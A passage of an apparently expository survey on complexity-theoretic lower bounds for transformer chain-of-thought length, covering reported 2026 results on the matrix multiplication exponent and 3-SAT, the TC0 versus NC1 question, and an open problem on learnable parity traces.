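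For decades, many researchers thought that $\omega$ might be 2. If so, Valiant's method would take roughly quadratic time, and the argument against linear traces would fail. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof in November 2026 that $\omega$ is exactly $9/4$. According to the proof, any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The machine-checked version covers only circuits without division, and nobody had announced an independent review of the full proof when it appeared.

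If the proof is correct, it rules out one way of avoiding the bound on traces, but the bound would still be conditional. The theorem is about arithmetic circuits, whereas recognising a language is a symbolic task that an algorithm could solve without multiplying matrices. The known lower bounds for context-free parsing are below $n^2$.

The bound would be modest even if Valiant's method were the best possible. A running time of $n^{2.25}$ implies a trace of at least about

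$$\sqrt{n^{2.25}} = n^{1.125}$$

tokens. For an input of 10,000 symbols, that is about 32,000 tokens, or roughly three per symbol, before logarithmic factors.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, takes exponential time in the worst case. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that on October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, along with a machine-checked proof. Hundreds of papers in fields from databases to geometry had relied on the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

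None of the trace bounds described here assume this hypothesis, or that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially quadratic time (the 3SUM hypothesis), or that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a graph takes essentially cubic time. The bounds for hard attention and limited bandwidth use no conjecture, and the conditional bounds for soft attention depend on separations between complexity classes such as TC0 and NC1. Triplet matching resembles 3SUM, but its last number is fixed, so only two numbers remain to be found. Sorting the list lets an algorithm find them in close to linear time.

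Had the exponential time hypothesis held, solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables would have taken $2^{cn}$ steps, and every correct transformer would have needed about $2^{cn/2}$ tokens. But a transformer can imitate the new algorithm with a subexponential trace, which gives an upper bound instead. Only a weaker lower bound remains, that 3-SAT has no polynomial-length trace unless P = NP. P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

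### The state of TC0 versus NC1

The conjecture that matters most for soft attention, TC0 ≠ NC1, is still unproved. *TC0 wires* lists it as open as of August 10, 2026, and news searches found no later resolution.

In one respect, the known results come close. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least

$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}$$

wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits, with $c \approx 2.41$. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that if the same formula held for every $c$ above 1, for some problem complete for NC1 and all large enough depths, then TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow. For a million bits and depth 10, the 1997 bound is about 1.002 million wires, barely more than one per bit. With $c = 1.1$ it would be about 206 million. *TC0 wires* reports no published improvement on 2.41.

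A bound this small could separate the classes, even though separating them means ruling out circuits of every polynomial size. The row of five objects shows why. Suppose a constant-depth circuit could combine $n$ shuffles with $n^3$ wires. For a million shuffles, that would be $10^{18}$ wires. But we could also split the shuffles into blocks of about 32, combine each block with a small copy of the circuit, and repeat this on the results. After four rounds one shuffle is left, and the total is about $10^9$ wires, or $n^{1.5}$. Smaller blocks and more rounds bring the exponent as close to 1 as we like, and the depth remains constant. So if someone proved that the task needs $n^{1.01}$ wires at every constant depth, no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size could do it.

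Current methods are still far from a direct proof, as the best bounds for depth-two circuits show. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, found a function that needs almost $n^{2.5}$ gates, or up to about 32 million for 1,000 bits. The previous bounds, from 2016, were below $n^2$. In August, Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR*, gave a lower bound of $n^3/\log^{12} n$ wires, up to a constant. If we ignore the constant, this is fewer than one wire per bit for a million bits, because the logarithmic factor is so large.

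Both results concern functions in $\mathrm{E}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP problems. These functions are much harder than anything in NC1, yet the best lower bound on the number of gates at depth two is still a fixed power of $n$. To separate TC0 from NC1 directly, researchers would have to show that some function in NC1, and so a much easier one, needs more than polynomially many gates at every constant depth.

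Progress on lower bounds for circuits without a depth limit has also been slow, though it has recently sped up. OpenAI's unconfirmed bound of $n(\log n)^a$ gates for detecting duplicates comes from its paper on matrix multiplication. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Or Zamir, one of the researchers who noticed the bound, said that if the chance of resolving P versus NP had been 1% the day before, it might now be 5%. The bound has no consequence for chain-of-thought length, because simulating even one forward pass takes far more gates.

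### Open Problem 5.1

The circuit barrier applies to proofs that no suitable weights exist, so a lower bound on the traces that training can *find* might avoid it. Hahn and Rofin's theorem on parity does not rule out such weights, but shows that small changes to them ruin the answer. It holds for soft attention and does not depend on any conjecture about circuits.

In Open Problem 5.1, Amiri and colleagues ask whether, under some other model of the transformer, tasks like parity have sublinear traces that the model can both express and learn. A soft-attention transformer can express parity with no trace at all, but training rarely finds that solution. It can learn to compute the running parity instead, which takes a trace of linear length.

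Much shorter running-parity traces remain possible in theory. Soft attention can express steps that each add $N^{0.9}$ new bits, and the sharpness bound does not rule them out. A trace made of such steps would need only $N^{0.1}$ tokens. But no theorem shows that training would find such a trace, and in experiments by Amiri and colleagues, training stopped working at about three new bits per token.
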